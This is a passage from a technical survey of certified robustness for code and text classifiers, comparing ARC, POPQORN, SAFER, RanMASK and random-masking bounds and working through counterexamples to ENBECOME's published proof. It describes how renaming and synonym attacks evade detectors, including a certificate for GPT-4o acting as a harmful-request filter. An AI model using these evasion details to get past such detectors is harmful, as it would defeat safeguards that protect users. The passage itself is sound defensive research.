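| Certified accuracy | 63.7 | 55.4 | 49.5 | 45.0 | 41.7 |

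At a budget of 5, one sentence can have about 10¹⁰ variants, yet certifying the whole test set took only a few minutes on one graphics processor. But the bounds loosen as the budget grows. When the budget rises from 1 to 3, certified accuracy falls by 14.2 points, while exhaustive accuracy falls by 5.4.

The ARC-trained LSTM has higher exhaustive accuracy than A3T's convolutional network on both specifications that the two papers share. Part of the lead comes from the architecture, since the LSTM also beats the convolutional network when both are trained ordinarily. For duplicated words and synonyms, ARC raised exhaustive accuracy by 8.9 points, less than the 14.8 points gained by A3T with enumeration, but unlike A3T it also provides a proof of robustness.

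Zhang and colleagues also tried A3T's mixture of search and bounds on the LSTM. Bounding only the duplications made the LSTM more robust, with 66.7% exhaustive accuracy against 64.0%, but ARC could certify only 15.9% of the sentences instead of 55.4%. For a code model, this means that leaving a rule out of the bounds during training is likely to reduce how many programs can be certified later, even if the model is robust to that rule.

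Training for the exact number of substitutions also improved accuracy. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* trains models with a method that allows a synonym at every position. On full IMDB reviews, a Bi-LSTM trained this way had 76.8% ordinary accuracy, and ARC certified 64.8% for two substitutions. Training the same kind of model for only two substitutions raised these figures to 86.3% and 71.0%.

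### Other ways to certify an LSTM

Before ARC, the leading certifier for LSTMs was *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), which computes linear bounds by working back from the output, as CROWN does. It also bounds the products of gates and memory above and below with linear functions. It lets each input embedding vary within a ball of fixed radius, so it cannot represent a deletion.

Zhang and colleagues allowed three synonym substitutions in each of 100 sentences and gave POPQORN a ball large enough to contain all the synonyms of a word. ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN 12.7 minutes. On the ARC-trained model, ARC certified 67% of the sentences, while POPQORN certified 22% and crashed on another 45%. On the ordinarily trained model, POPQORN certified 28% and ARC 5%, even though POPQORN had to cover a larger set. Linear bounds like POPQORN's are therefore the better choice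 for an existing LSTM that nobody can retrain, if the longer running time is acceptable.

SAFER, by Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), certifies word substitutions by randomized smoothing. With the ARC-trained Bi-LSTM as its base classifier, it certified 86.7% of IMDB reviews for up to two substitutions, while ARC certified 79.6%. With a model trained by data augmentation, SAFER certified 89.7% and ARC certified 0.1%. These figures are not directly comparable, because SAFER's certificates apply to a majority vote and have a 1% chance of error. SAFER also covers only substitutions and needs thousands of model runs per review.

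### Making a renaming consistent

The published recurrence follows the specification language in renaming each occurrence of a name independently. This loosens the bounds, and for some flaws it also prevents a correct detector from being certified. A detector of use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, must distinguish `free(p); use(p);` from `free(p); use(q);`. If `p` and `q` can take names from the same list, independent renaming can turn either fragment into the other, so a detector certified on that set must give both the same label.

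ARC's equations can enforce consistency if the certifier keeps separate boxes for different choices of name, though no experiment in the paper does this. When the recurrence reaches the first occurrence of a variable, the certifier would make one box for each permitted name. At later occurrences, it would update each box using that box's name. After the last occurrence, the choice no longer matters, so it could join the boxes again. To get the number of boxes at any point, multiply together the number of permitted names for each variable that is between its first and last occurrence.

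In `count_big`, with six names per variable, all three variables are open from `int i` to `a[i]`, which requires 216 boxes. Fewer are enough before and after that stretch. Renaming alone takes 3,667 interval steps, compared with 47 if the occurrences are independent and 10,152 for running each of the 216 programs separately. The saving grows when variables are open for less time. A function with ten variables and ten names for each has 10¹⁰ consistent renamings if the lists are disjoint, but if at most two variables are open at a time, 100 boxes are enough. The certifier can also drop any box in which two open variables share a name.

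Long lists of names remain a problem, since 1,000 names for each of three open variables would require a billion boxes. One could divide each list into, say, four groups of names with similar embeddings and track only each variable's group, which needs 4³ = 64 boxes. Every occurrence of a variable then uses the box around that variable's group. This is sound because a consistent renaming gives all occurrences of a variable the same name, and so the same group. It is tighter than treating the occurrences as fully independent because two occurrences of a variable can no longer take names from different groups.

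Some tests of code models cover a much narrower set of edits. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes one that renames only the most frequently referenced variable throughout the prompt. With 1,000 permitted names, certifying a classifier against that edit would require at most 1,000 boxes at a time.

The model must also retain the name between two uses, and the bounds must stay tight over that distance. Jia and colleagues trained a toy LSTM to compare the first word of a sequence with the last, and it showed that certified training can preserve such a memory. However, the sequences had only 3 to 10 words, and the model first needed several epochs of training without any certified objective.

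Functions are much longer, so boxes are unlikely to work well on them without certified training. Xie and Alanwar tested ordinarily trained LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler gated network), and boxes certified nothing once the changed token was 128 or more steps from the output.

Splitting the bounds into cases helps only a little. Lin and Hong (2026) tested this on LSTMs with at most seven steps in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*. At seven steps, linear bounds failed on all 50 images at some noise level up to 0.1, and splitting verified 8 to 15 of them. ARC's results on IMDB are more encouraging because the reviews are far longer than seven words, but those results cover one or two synonym substitutions, not the renaming of a variable throughout a program.

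### Does ARC work only for small rule sets and LSTMs?

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) raise that objection in *RS-Del*, which certifies malware detectors by random deletion instead. The objection is right about ARC as published, although the published cost formula seems to contradict its first half. With 20 rules and a budget of 1 each, there are 2²⁰ tallies, about a million, because each rule can act zero times or once. The formula makes the cost proportional to only 20 · L because it multiplies the budgets δ rather than δ + 1. For the five phrase and synonym rules above, the product of the budgets is 2, but there are 48 tallies. A separate budget of 1 for each of the 121 transformations that Asgari and colleagues counted would give up to 2.7 × 10³⁶ tallies.

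A shared budget removes most of the difficulty. If the specification allows at most three edits in total, whichever rules they come from, the certifier needs only four tallies, for 0 to 3 edits, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of rules. The resulting set includes three uses of the same rule, which separate budgets of 1 would exclude. The number of replacements within a rule has little effect on running time, because a thousand names still make one box, though a larger and looser one.

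The second half of the objection is too strict. Besides the Bi-LSTM and Tree-LSTM, Zhang and colleagues extend the method to LSTMs with attention, which use the state at every token instead of only the last. This version also has to bound states partway through a replacement, so the number of steps grows by a factor of up to the length of the longest replacement, which is 12 for the dead statement in `count_big`. The recurrence doesn't depend on the LSTM's gates, only on the model reading tokens in order and keeping a state of fixed size, as GRUs and Mamba do. A shallow convolutional network with pooling would also qualify, because one can compute it with a state that holds the last few tokens and the pooled values so far.

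Transformers do not fit this pattern. A left-to-right transformer stores vectors for every earlier token, so its state grows with the input, and two states of different lengths have no join. CodeBERT reads in both directions, so an edit near the end of a function changes the vectors at the beginning, and no prefix has a state that the certifier could reuse.

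## Certifying by hiding names at random

Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over altered copies of the input, can certify a transformer's robustness because the proof doesn't depend on the network's internals. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on the limits of certificates, that the method suits almost any architecture because it changes only what happens before the input layer and after the output.

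### Why similar copies get similar votes

Let f be the base classifier. A random alteration turns the program x into a copy Z, and the vote share p_c(x) of label c is the probability that f(Z) = c. The smoothed classifier g returns the label with the largest vote share.

Now let x′ be a renamed version of x. Suppose that we can draw the copies in pairs, one from x and one from x′, so that the two are identical with probability 1 − D. On identical copies f must return the same label, whatever it has learned. Only the other pairs can vote differently, so

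|p_c(x) − p_c(x′)| ≤ D for every label c.

If "vulnerable" gets 90% of the votes on x and D is 0.3, it gets at least 60% on x′ and still wins. It is hard to find an alteration that makes D small but leaves enough of the program for the model to classify it.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used Gaussian noise on images. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, restate their result. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winner stays the same for every change to the pixel values shorter than

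R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A and p_B are the two largest vote shares, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With two labels and p_A = 0.933, R is 1.5σ.

Adding a little noise to a pixel changes its brightness slightly, but adding noise to a token's number in the model's vocabulary is meaningless, because the numbering is arbitrary. One can add noise to the embeddings instead, but then the certified radius is a distance between embeddings. If the embeddings of the old and new names are a distance d apart, renaming a variable with m uses moves the input by d√m. Renaming `i`, which has four uses in `count_big`, therefore moves the input by 2d. Such a certificate covers only new names whose embeddings are close to the old one's, and an attacker can choose a name whose embedding is far away.

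### The masking bound

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep k randomly chosen pixels of an image and replace the rest with a symbol that means "unknown", instead of adding noise. Their proof of robustness also works for the names in a program.

Suppose x has h identifiers. Choose k of them at random, with every set of k equally likely. Keep their names and replace all the others with neutral placeholders. Let x′ be the same program with r identifiers renamed, and choose the same k identifiers in both. If none of the r renamed identifiers is among the k, the two copies are identical. Writing C(h, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from h, C(h − r, k) of the C(h, k) possible choices avoid the renamed identifiers. Therefore

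D = 1 − C(h − r, k)/C(h, k).

With two labels, the winner keeps its majority if its share minus D is above one half. In practice the test uses a lower confidence bound p̲ on that share:

p̲ − D > 1/2.

The largest r that passes is the certified radius. For 100 unanimous votes and an error probability of 0.001, p̲ is 0.933, as calculated earlier. For a function with seven identifiers, this gives:

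| Names kept (k) | D for r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 (all) |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.524 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.714 | 0.886 | 0.971 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.857 | 0.971 | 1 | 0 |

For k = 1 and r = 3, the test compares 0.933 − 0.429 = 0.504 with 0.5 and just passes.

The bound holds for any new name, even one that takes up more tokens than the old one, because the proof assumes nothing about the copies in which a changed name is visible.

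The test is still valid with more than two labels, but it requires an absolute majority. Levine and Feizi give a second test, in which the winner's lower bound minus D must exceed every other label's upper bound plus D. With shares of 45%, 20%, 20% and 15%, only the second test can succeed. However, it requires the confidence bounds on all the shares to hold at once, which makes each bound looser.

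### Counting votes, exactly or by sampling

The example with seven identifiers and k = 1 has only seven different copies, so one can run the model on all of them instead of estimating the vote from samples. Each renamed identifier can change one vote, so a vote of 7 to 0 survives three renamings, 6 to 1 survives two, and 5 to 2 survives one. These certificates are deterministic if f always returns the same label for the same input. For k = 3, an exact count takes 35 runs, which is fewer than the 100 samples.

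Enumeration is practical more often than one might think. A text of 20 words with five hidden has only 15,504 masked versions. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, rule out enumeration even for this case, but their count of 1,860,480 includes every order of picking the same five words, which makes no difference to the result. With 30 identifiers and k = 5 there are 142,506 versions, and sampling becomes the sensible choice.

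When the votes aren't unanimous, the usual lower bound on the true share of votes for c is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If n_c of n sampled copies vote for c, the bound is the share at which n_c or more votes for c would have probability α, the accepted chance of error. It equals the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters n_c and n − n_c + 1, which reduces to α^(1/n) when all n votes agree.

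With 99 votes out of 100, the bound drops from 0.933 to 0.911, and the radius for k = 1 drops from 3 to 2. With 990 out of 1,000, the bound is 0.976 and the radius is 3 again. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler, but for 100 unanimous votes it gives a bound of only about 0.81 and a radius of 2.

One also has to choose the label before drawing the sample used to bound its share of the vote, because otherwise chance variation in a single sample could both determine the label and inflate its bound. Levine and Feizi choose the label with 1,000 copies and bound its share with 10,000 new ones. Their certificate applies to the true majority on x′, but running the smoothed classifier on x′ only estimates that majority from another sample. The classifier therefore abstains when the vote is too close, and its answers have a separate, small chance of error.

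More votes help only up to a point, because D must be below one half even when the true share is 1. Since C(h − r, k)/C(h, k) is at most (1 − r/h)^k, the renamed share r/h must stay below 1 − 2^(−1/k). This limit is 50% of the identifiers for k = 1, 29% for k = 2, 13% for k = 5 and 7% for k = 10.

### What the model loses

Hiding more names lowers D, but it also gives the base classifier less information, and its mistakes reduce the vote share. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. With 100 pixels kept, the smoothed classifier was right on 98.8% of the images, and its median certified radius was 4 pixels. With 45 kept, accuracy was 96.7% and the median radius was 8. With 10 kept, accuracy fell to 74.9% and the median radius to 0. They trained the base classifier on images with the same number of visible pixels, because an ordinary classifier is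 not trained on such inputs.

A code model would lose less, because only the names that programmers choose need hiding. Operators, control flow and calls to library functions such as `free` stay visible. However, at k = 1 the input never contains two programmer-chosen names at once, so the model cannot use the fact that one buffer is called `src` and another `dst`.

At k = 0 the model receives no chosen names. Every program then has only one copy, D is 0 for every renaming, and a single run determines the label. This is the preprocessing with `VAR0` and `VAR1` described earlier. It covers an attacker who renames everything, which no k ≥ 1 can do because D is 1 for such a renaming. If the placeholders reduce accuracy as little as in the test by Li and colleagues, there is little reason to keep any names. Smoothing with k ≥ 1 is worthwhile only if the names improve accuracy noticeably and a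 limit on the number of renamed identifiers is realistic.

### Placeholders that don't leak

Each hidden variable should get its own placeholder, used everywhere the variable appears. If one mask symbol replaced every hidden name, a detector could no longer distinguish `free(p); use(p);` from `free(p); use(q);`.

The numbering must not depend on the original names. If we keep `a` in `count_big`, hide `i` and `k`, and number the hidden variables alphabetically, `i` becomes `VAR0` and `k` becomes `VAR1`. If an attacker then renames `k` to `b`, the two placeholders swap, because `b` comes before `i`. The copies now differ although no changed name is visible, so the proof fails. Numbering by first appearance avoids this, because renaming does not change the order in which variables appear. A placeholder that recorded the length of the hidden name would have the same fault as alphabetical numbering.

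The preprocessor must also count each declared variable as a separate identifier, even when two share a name. If two loops each declare their own `i`, an attacker can rename just one of them. The preprocessor should also remove comments, since some editors change the names in them when renaming a variable.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem with English text. It fills the hidden positions with synonyms of the hidden words, then keeps only the copies in the largest cluster of similar meanings. It still uses the masking bound, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. But if an attacker replaces a hidden word, the synonyms that fill its position change too, so the copies may differ even when all the visible words are unchanged, and the masking proof does not cover that case.

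Replacing hidden names with random ones would be sound but less informative, because the model could not distinguish real names from random ones. Levine and Feizi compared their method with an earlier one that gives pixels random values. The median certified radius on handwritten digits was 8 pixels with the "unknown" symbol and 4 with random values.

### RanMASK and its correction factor

RanMASK, a method by Zeng and colleagues, replaces random words in an English text with the mask symbol used in BERT's training. It covers both misspellings and synonyms without needing a list of either.

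Zeng and colleagues also tighten the bound. When an attacker changes some words, a label can lose only the votes it had among copies that keep at least one changed word. If β is its share of those votes, then

p_c(x) − p_c(x′) ≤ βD.

This inequality is correct, and Levine and Feizi's bound is the case β = 1. But β depends on which words the attacker changes. To estimate it, Zeng and colleagues drew 200 random sets of positions, sampled 10,000 masks for each, and averaged the results. The average was close to the overall vote share, so they used the vote share as β in their experiments.

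An attacker can choose which identifiers to rename, so a β that assumes random positions can be too low. Suppose there are seven identifiers, k = 1 and the vote is 5 to 2. For two renamings D is 2/7, and with β = 5/7 the test gives 5/7 − (5/7)(2/7) = 0.51, which passes. But if the attacker renames two identifiers whose copies vote with the majority, β is 1 for those two and the vote can become 3 to 4. A sound test would need the largest β over all the sets of identifiers an attacker could choose.

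RanMASK's published radii are therefore estimates. With 90% of the words hidden, the smoothed classifier labelled 91.1% of news articles correctly and had a median radius of five words. For film-review sentences, the best median radius was two words, with 83.3% accuracy. Training on these sentences failed when 90% of the words were hidden, because the few words that express an opinion were usually hidden too. *MaskPure* (2024), a related defence for text, also approximates β by the vote share. ENBECOME, which Han and colleagues built for code models, also has a factor β in its test.

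Even with the sound bound, hiding tokens suits renaming less well than hiding identifiers does. Renaming all three variables of `count_big` changes nine of its 47 tokens, and 100 unanimous votes can certify against nine changed tokens only if each copy shows at most two of the 47.

### SAFER: drawing from overlapping lists

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace every word with one drawn at random from a list of its neighbours. The lists of two synonyms overlap, so a text and its altered version often produce the same copies. Let q be the smallest overlap between a word's list and the list of any of its permitted synonyms, as a fraction of the list's length. If an attacker may replace R words, then

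D = 1 − q₁q₂⋯q_R,

where the q's are the R smallest in the text. The proof requires that a word and its synonyms have lists of equal length, since otherwise the shared copies would not be equally likely. The attacker's synonyms must also be known in advance, as Zeng and colleagues object.

SAFER can certify texts in which every word may change. On film reviews with a convolutional network, lists of up to 20 words gave 88.5% ordinary and 65.6% certified accuracy. Lists of up to 100 words raised certified accuracy to 81.2% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but with lists of up to 1,000, both accuracies fell below 68%. With BERT as the base classifier, certified accuracy was 87.4%. Each certificate used 5,000 copies of the text.

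For code, one would draw a single new name per variable and use it at every occurrence. If every overlap is 0.9, renaming the three variables of `count_big` gives D = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27, which is easily small enough to certify with 100 unanimous votes. Drawing a separate name for each of the nine occurrences would give D = 0.61, which is too large for a certificate. Two variables may occasionally get the same name, but the proof still holds, because the copies are only inputs for the model and need not compile. If all the permitted names of a variable share one list, D is 0, and the name gives the model no information except which list it came from.

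Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, give a general way to calculate such bounds. They rank the possible copies by how much more likely each is under x than under x′, and assume that the model's votes for the label fall on the highest-ranked copies first. For the masking scheme above, this again gives p − D. They applied the method to GPT-4o as a detector of harmful requests, using random tokens as the alteration, and certified robustness to an average of 2.02 substituted tokens. The experiment needed only the model's answers, but it did not involve source code.

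### Text-CRS and edits other than renaming

*Text-CRS* uses a different kind of noise for each kind of edit. For synonym swaps, it picks close synonyms more often than distant ones, so "good" becomes "excellent" more often than "admirable". With BERT and the mildest noise, this certified 89.6% of film reviews, compared with 86.4% for SAFER. For reordering, it shuffles words within groups. For insertions and deletions, it shuffles the whole text and either adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings or blanks some of them at random.

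Shuffling hardly affects the topic of a news article. At the strongest shuffling setting, Zhang, Hong and colleagues certified 94.4% of their news articles against reordering, slightly more than the 93.7% that an ordinary BERT classified correctly. In a program, however, the order of statements often determines whether the code is safe. `use(p); free(p);` is correct and `free(p); use(p);` is a use-after-free error, but they contain the same tokens. A complete shuffle produces each ordering of those tokens with the same probability from either program, so the smoothed detector must give both the same label. The insertion and deletion certificates of *Text-CRS* are therefore of little use for finding such flaws.

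The idea behind SAFER extends to rewrites with a few interchangeable forms. If a preprocessor recognises `k++` and `k += 1` when they are used as statements and picks one form by coin toss, both originals produce the same distribution of copies, and the rewrite adds nothing to D. Always choosing `k++` has the same effect without randomness. Neither approach works for dead code, which has no short list of equivalent forms, so smoothing against it needs an alteration that removes tokens, such as random deletion.

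## Checking a published certificate for neural code models

In March 2026, Han and colleagues presented ENBECOME, a smoothing method which they describe as the first to provide certified robustness for neural code models. It needs no training or access to the model's weights, and it did well against attacks. But the proof behind its certificates has two errors: it treats edited names as if they were hidden, and it multiplies two probabilities that may depend on each other. These objections follow from the proof itself, not from a published critique, and each has a counterexample small enough to check by hand.

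### How ENBECOME works and how it performed

ENBECOME makes 100 copies of a program. In each copy, it picks about 90% of the identifiers at random and makes random character edits to their names, so `buffer` might become `bufer` or `buffxr`. The model labels every copy, and ENBECOME returns the majority label. It then calculates a certified radius, counted in identifiers, from the size of the majority.

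Han and colleagues tested it on CodeBERT with three attacks. MHM and ALERT rename identifiers, while CODA targets the structure of the code. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Defect detection, undefended | With ENBECOME | Clone detection, undefended | With ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 36.12 | 8.80 | 8.71 | 0.95 |
| ALERT | 46.80 | 8.74 | 17.73 | 1.36 |
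| CODA | 44.39 | 11.70 | 38.10 | 1.68 |
| Average | 42.43 | 9.74 | 21.51 | 1.33 |

With RoPGen and SPACE, two defences that retrain the model, the average attack success rates in defect detection were 21.77% and 27.29%. ENBECOME's accuracy on that task was 62.15%, which is 0.29 points higher than the undefended model's 61.86%, although the abstract calls the difference a drop. ENBECOME took 0.724 seconds per defect prediction, while the retrained models took 0.010 to 0.016 seconds per sample across the two tasks.

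The mean certified radius was 1.63 identifiers in defect detection, where a function has 6.55 identifiers on average, and 2.39 out of 8.20 in clone detection. Han and colleagues also ran ALERT against other models in defect detection:

| Model | Accuracy, undefended → ENBECOME | Attack success, undefended → ENBECOME | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31 → 63.10 | 79.11 → 25.46 | 1.43 |
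| CodeBERT | 61.86 → 62.15 | 46.80 → 8.74 | 1.85 |
| CodeT5 | 64.20 → 63.61 | 77.88 → 13.32 | 1.61 |
| StarCoder | 50.14 → 49.01 | 86.54 → 30.04 | 1.74 |
| CodeLlama | 48.16 → 45.75 | 68.74 → 28.65 | 1.02 |

CodeBERT's radius is 1.85 here but 1.63 in the main experiment, although the model and task are the same. StarCoder and CodeLlama with ENBECOME give the wrong label more often than the right one, so in practice many of their certificates would apply to wrong answers.

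The abstract states that changes to "no more than 1.63 identifiers" provably have no effect, but 1.63 is a mean, and it would not be a guarantee for any particular function even if every radius were sound. The vote mislabels about 38% of the functions, which get no certificate, and the radius varies among the rest.

### Character edits leave traces of the old name

Let x′ be the program x with r identifiers renamed. The proof pairs each copy of x with a copy of x′ in which ENBECOME has edited the same identifiers. If the edited identifiers include all the renamed ones, the proof assumes the two copies are identical. This holds when a neutral placeholder replaces each selected name, as in the masking bound, but not for character edits. If an attacker renames `inverse` to `CPUArchState`, a copy of x might contain `invrse` and the matching copy of x′ might contain `CPUArchStae`, so the model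 can still distinguish the two copies.

For example, suppose a base classifier answers "safe" if the first identifier has fewer than 20 characters and "vulnerable" otherwise. Its input is a function with seven identifiers, the first of which is `buf`, and the random edits change a name's length by only a few characters. The classifier then labels all 100 copies "safe", and the lower bound on the vote share is 0.933.

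ENBECOME's test for r renamings is

p̲ − D · p̄ > 1/2,

where p̲ and p̄ are the lower and upper bounds on the vote share and D is the same fraction as in the masking bound. If each copy leaves one of the seven names unedited, D is r/7. For three renamings the test gives 0.933 − 0.429 = 0.504 and passes. But if the attacker renames only `buf`, to a name with 40 characters, the first identifier is far too long in every copy and all 100 votes change to "vulnerable".

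(Han and colleagues use k both for the number of edited identifiers and for the number left alone. The calculation above uses the second meaning. With the first, k would be 6 and D would be 0.857 for a single renaming, so even a unanimous vote would fail.)

The proof makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so it must hold for this one, even though no real detector works this way. Real models can also pick up such traces, since `CPUArchState` is still recognisable with a letter missing.

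A better formula could not fix these certificates, because when two names are far apart, no edited version of one is also an edited version of the other. Then x and x′ have no copies in common, D is 1, and the votes on x provide no information about the votes on x′. At best, character edits could support a certificate against new names that differ from the old ones by a few characters.

An experiment by Han and colleagues also suggests that traces remain. They varied the share of identifiers that ENBECOME edits, and ALERT succeeded 10.2% of the time at a share of 0.3, 9.4% at 0.6 and 9.1% at 1.0. At 1.0, ENBECOME edits every name, so the formula gives D = 0 and would certify every clear majority against renaming all identifiers. With true placeholders, renaming would indeed leave the distribution of copies unchanged. The 9.1% doesn't strictly contradict the formula, because close votes and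 programs that the vote already mislabelled could account for some of it.

### Multiplying probabilities that are not independent

Replacing the character edits with placeholders would fix that problem but not the next step of the proof. Let A be the event that the model gives a copy the label c, and B the event that at least one renamed identifier is visible in the copy. An attacker can take away only the votes for which both A and B hold. Han and colleagues bound their share by

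P(A and B) ≤ P(A) · P(B).

This holds if A and B are independent, or if seeing the renamed identifiers makes the label c less likely. It fails if seeing them makes c more likely, as it does for the identifiers an attacker would want to rename.

Suppose a program has ten identifiers and each copy shows four of them, with placeholders for the other six. There are 210 possible copies, and 84 of them show identifier 1. Let the base classifier be right on all 84 of these and on 95 of the other 126. The attacker then renames identifier 1:

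| | Copies | Correct votes before | Correct votes after, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier 1 visible | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| Identifier 1 hidden | 126 | 95 | 95 |
| Total | 210 | 179 (85.2%) | 95 (45.2%) |

For one renaming, D is 84/210 = 0.4. The product rule gives 0.852 − 0.4 × 0.852 = 0.511, which is above one half, so it certifies the program. But after the renaming, the correct label's share of the votes can fall to 45.2%, which loses when there are two labels. The rule subtracts only about 72 votes (85.2% of 84), while the correct label can lose all 84.

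This example counts every possible copy, so it has no sampling error. With 100 random copies, the confidence bounds are usually so wide that the mistake doesn't change the certified radius. For a function with seven identifiers, one of them visible in each copy, the product rule gives a larger radius than the sound bound only if 78 or 79 copies agree. The error therefore probably affects few radii in ENBECOME's usual setting, but it matters more as the number of copies grows. If the exact vote share were known, the product rule would certify one renaming for the same function from a share of 58.3%, whereas the sound bound requires 64.3%.

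RanMASK's test is almost the same, because Zeng and colleagues use the overall vote share in place of β. But they call this an approximation, whereas Han and colleagues present the product as a theorem.

### A radius that may be one too large

ENBECOME finds the radius by raising r from 0 until the test fails. Han and colleagues describe the search as returning the first value of r that fails, and they say the label is safe if fewer than r identifiers change. A returned value of 2 would therefore cover one renaming, but the abstract treats the average returned value as the number of changes the certificate covers.

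If the published averages come from this search, they are too high even by the method's own test. If mislabelled programs count as zero and nearly every correctly labelled one gets at least 1, subtracting the extra identifier would lower the mean from 1.63 to about 1.0 in defect detection and from 2.39 to about 1.4 in clone detection.

RanMASK's published procedure has the same loop, and its results show the effect. Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of one word on film reviews with 20% of the words hidden. But each word is then visible in about 80% of the copies, so changing it can affect about 80% of them, and even a unanimous vote fails the test. *MaskPure*, which follows a similar process, also has a median radius of one word, with only 10% of the words hidden.

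A separate experiment fits this explanation. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) trained their own RanMASK models on the same news dataset. They found median radii of 2, 4 and 4 at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, where Zeng and colleagues had reported 3, 5 and 5.

### What the attack results support

The drop in attack success from 42.43% to 9.74% was measured, so it does not depend on the proof being correct. ENBECOME also reduced ALERT's success against all five models in the table. On CodeChef, another defect-detection dataset, attack success fell from 81.53% to 17.12%, while accuracy fell by 4.26 points. These results are good evidence that random edits to names disrupt the attacks tested, but weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts to the defence.

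A majority vote can hinder an attack without making the model much more robust. Many attacks change one name or word at a time and keep the change that lowers the correct label's score the most. If small changes barely move the vote, the attacker cannot tell which of them help. Zeng and colleagues measured this on news articles with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. When they took a majority vote over copies of each article with 5% of the words hidden, accuracy under attack was 68.6%. When they added up the model's scores on the copies instead, it was 13.2%. The same change lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 26.1% for SAFER, a defense that replaces words with random synonyms.

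*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports a related effect in a model trained on randomly masked text. The model resisted attacks best when each prediction used only one masked copy of the input, and it became more vulnerable with more copies. The paper's explanation is that random masking had mostly confused the attack rather than made the model robust.

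ENBECOME doesn't follow that pattern. ALERT's success rate was 8.8% with 100 copies and 8.9% with both 1,000 and 10,000, so sampling noise probably isn't what stops the attack. But a vote over 10,000 copies can still hide small changes in the model's scores. Repeating the attacks with summed scores instead of votes would show how much of the improvement comes from hiding those changes.

The model the attacker searches against also matters. Han and colleagues measure attack success as the share of adversarial programs that the defended model mislabels, but their formula doesn't specify how the attacker found those programs. Huang and colleagues report one figure for direct attacks and another for transfer attacks. In a direct attack, the attacker can query the defended model and see its confidence. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds adversarial texts for the undefended model and then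 tries them on the defended one. A defence that only blocks transferred examples gives little protection against an attacker who can query the defended model.

For some attacks, measurements are the only evidence of robustness. A radius counted in identifiers does not cover CODA's structural changes, so even a correct proof would not explain why CODA's success rate fell from 44.39% to 11.70%. An attacker who renames every identifier is also outside the radius, because D is then 1.

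### Repairing the certificate

A sound version of ENBECOME must replace each selected name with a placeholder that doesn't depend on the old name, and it must use the bound of Levine and Feizi, which subtracts D itself rather than D times the vote share. In the example with ten identifiers, this gives 0.852 − 0.4 = 0.452, and the certifier issues no certificate. The result is exactly the vote share after the worst renaming, so the vote share alone can't give a better bound. The search must also return the last r that passed.

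The repair need not reduce the largest possible radius by much. With seven identifiers, one of them visible, 100 unanimous votes still certify three renamings. Nobody knows how often a code model would vote unanimously on copies with placeholders. ENBECOME's copies still contain most of the letters of the original names, which may be one reason accuracy barely changed.

Short functions could get larger radii if each identifier were hidden independently with a fixed probability, as Chen and colleagues do with tokens, instead of hiding a fixed share. With a probability of 0.9, all r renamed names are hidden with probability 0.9ʳ, so D = 1 − 0.9ʳ, however many identifiers the function has. The radius is then five with 100 unanimous votes, partly because 48% of the copies of a function with seven identifiers show none of its names. With a probability of 0.95, the certificate would cover renaming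 all seven, but about 70% of the copies would show no names, so it would be simpler to replace every name and run the model once.

The repair would produce a different smoothed classifier, so all the published figures for accuracy, votes, radii and attack success would have to be measured again. The base model may also need training on code with placeholders. Huang and colleagues fine-tune theirs on randomly altered text because this improves its performance. With such training, ENBECOME would lose its advantage of needing none. Random names, the sound but less informative alternative to placeholders, might work better for a base model without this training.

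For practical use, ENBECOME also needs a separate second sample, because it chooses the label and bounds that label's vote share with the same 100 copies. This does no harm in the experiments, because the test set fixes the correct label in advance. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to certify it. If ENBECOME's running time grew in proportion, 5,000 copies would take about 36 seconds per function.

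The new results should include certified accuracy at each radius, as Levine and Feizi report for images, because a few large radii and many small ones can give the same mean.

Attack tests also need a long time limit, because a slow defence can look robust if attacks run out of time. Huang and colleagues counted any attack still running after ten minutes as failed. On their longest texts, every run of Clare, an attack that can insert, replace and merge words, timed out against both smoothed models. ENBECOME takes 0.724 seconds per prediction, so an attack can make only about 830 queries to it in ten minutes, whereas Clare made an average of 8,891 queries against one of the smoothed models on short news articles.

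One useful check that doesn't require repairing the certificate is to count the identifiers changed in each successful renaming attack on ENBECOME and compare that number with the radius ENBECOME gave the original program. Apart from errors in estimating the vote on the altered program, a sound certificate with a 0.1% chance of error should fail for at most about one program in 1,000. A clearly higher rate would show that the faults in the proof affect real code models, not just classifiers built as counterexamples.

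## Certifying against a limited number of sequence edits

Edit distance counts an inserted token as one change, so it suits attacks that add or remove content, such as dead code in a function or padding in an executable file. Masking names cannot certify robustness to an inserted statement, because masking keeps every token in its place and an insertion shifts all the later ones.

RS-Del, the random-deletion method of Huang and colleagues, certifies robustness to a limited number of sequence edits. It makes copies of the input sequence, deletes each element independently with probability p, and closes the gaps. The base classifier labels each copy, and the method returns the majority label. The elements can be bytes, tokens or larger units.

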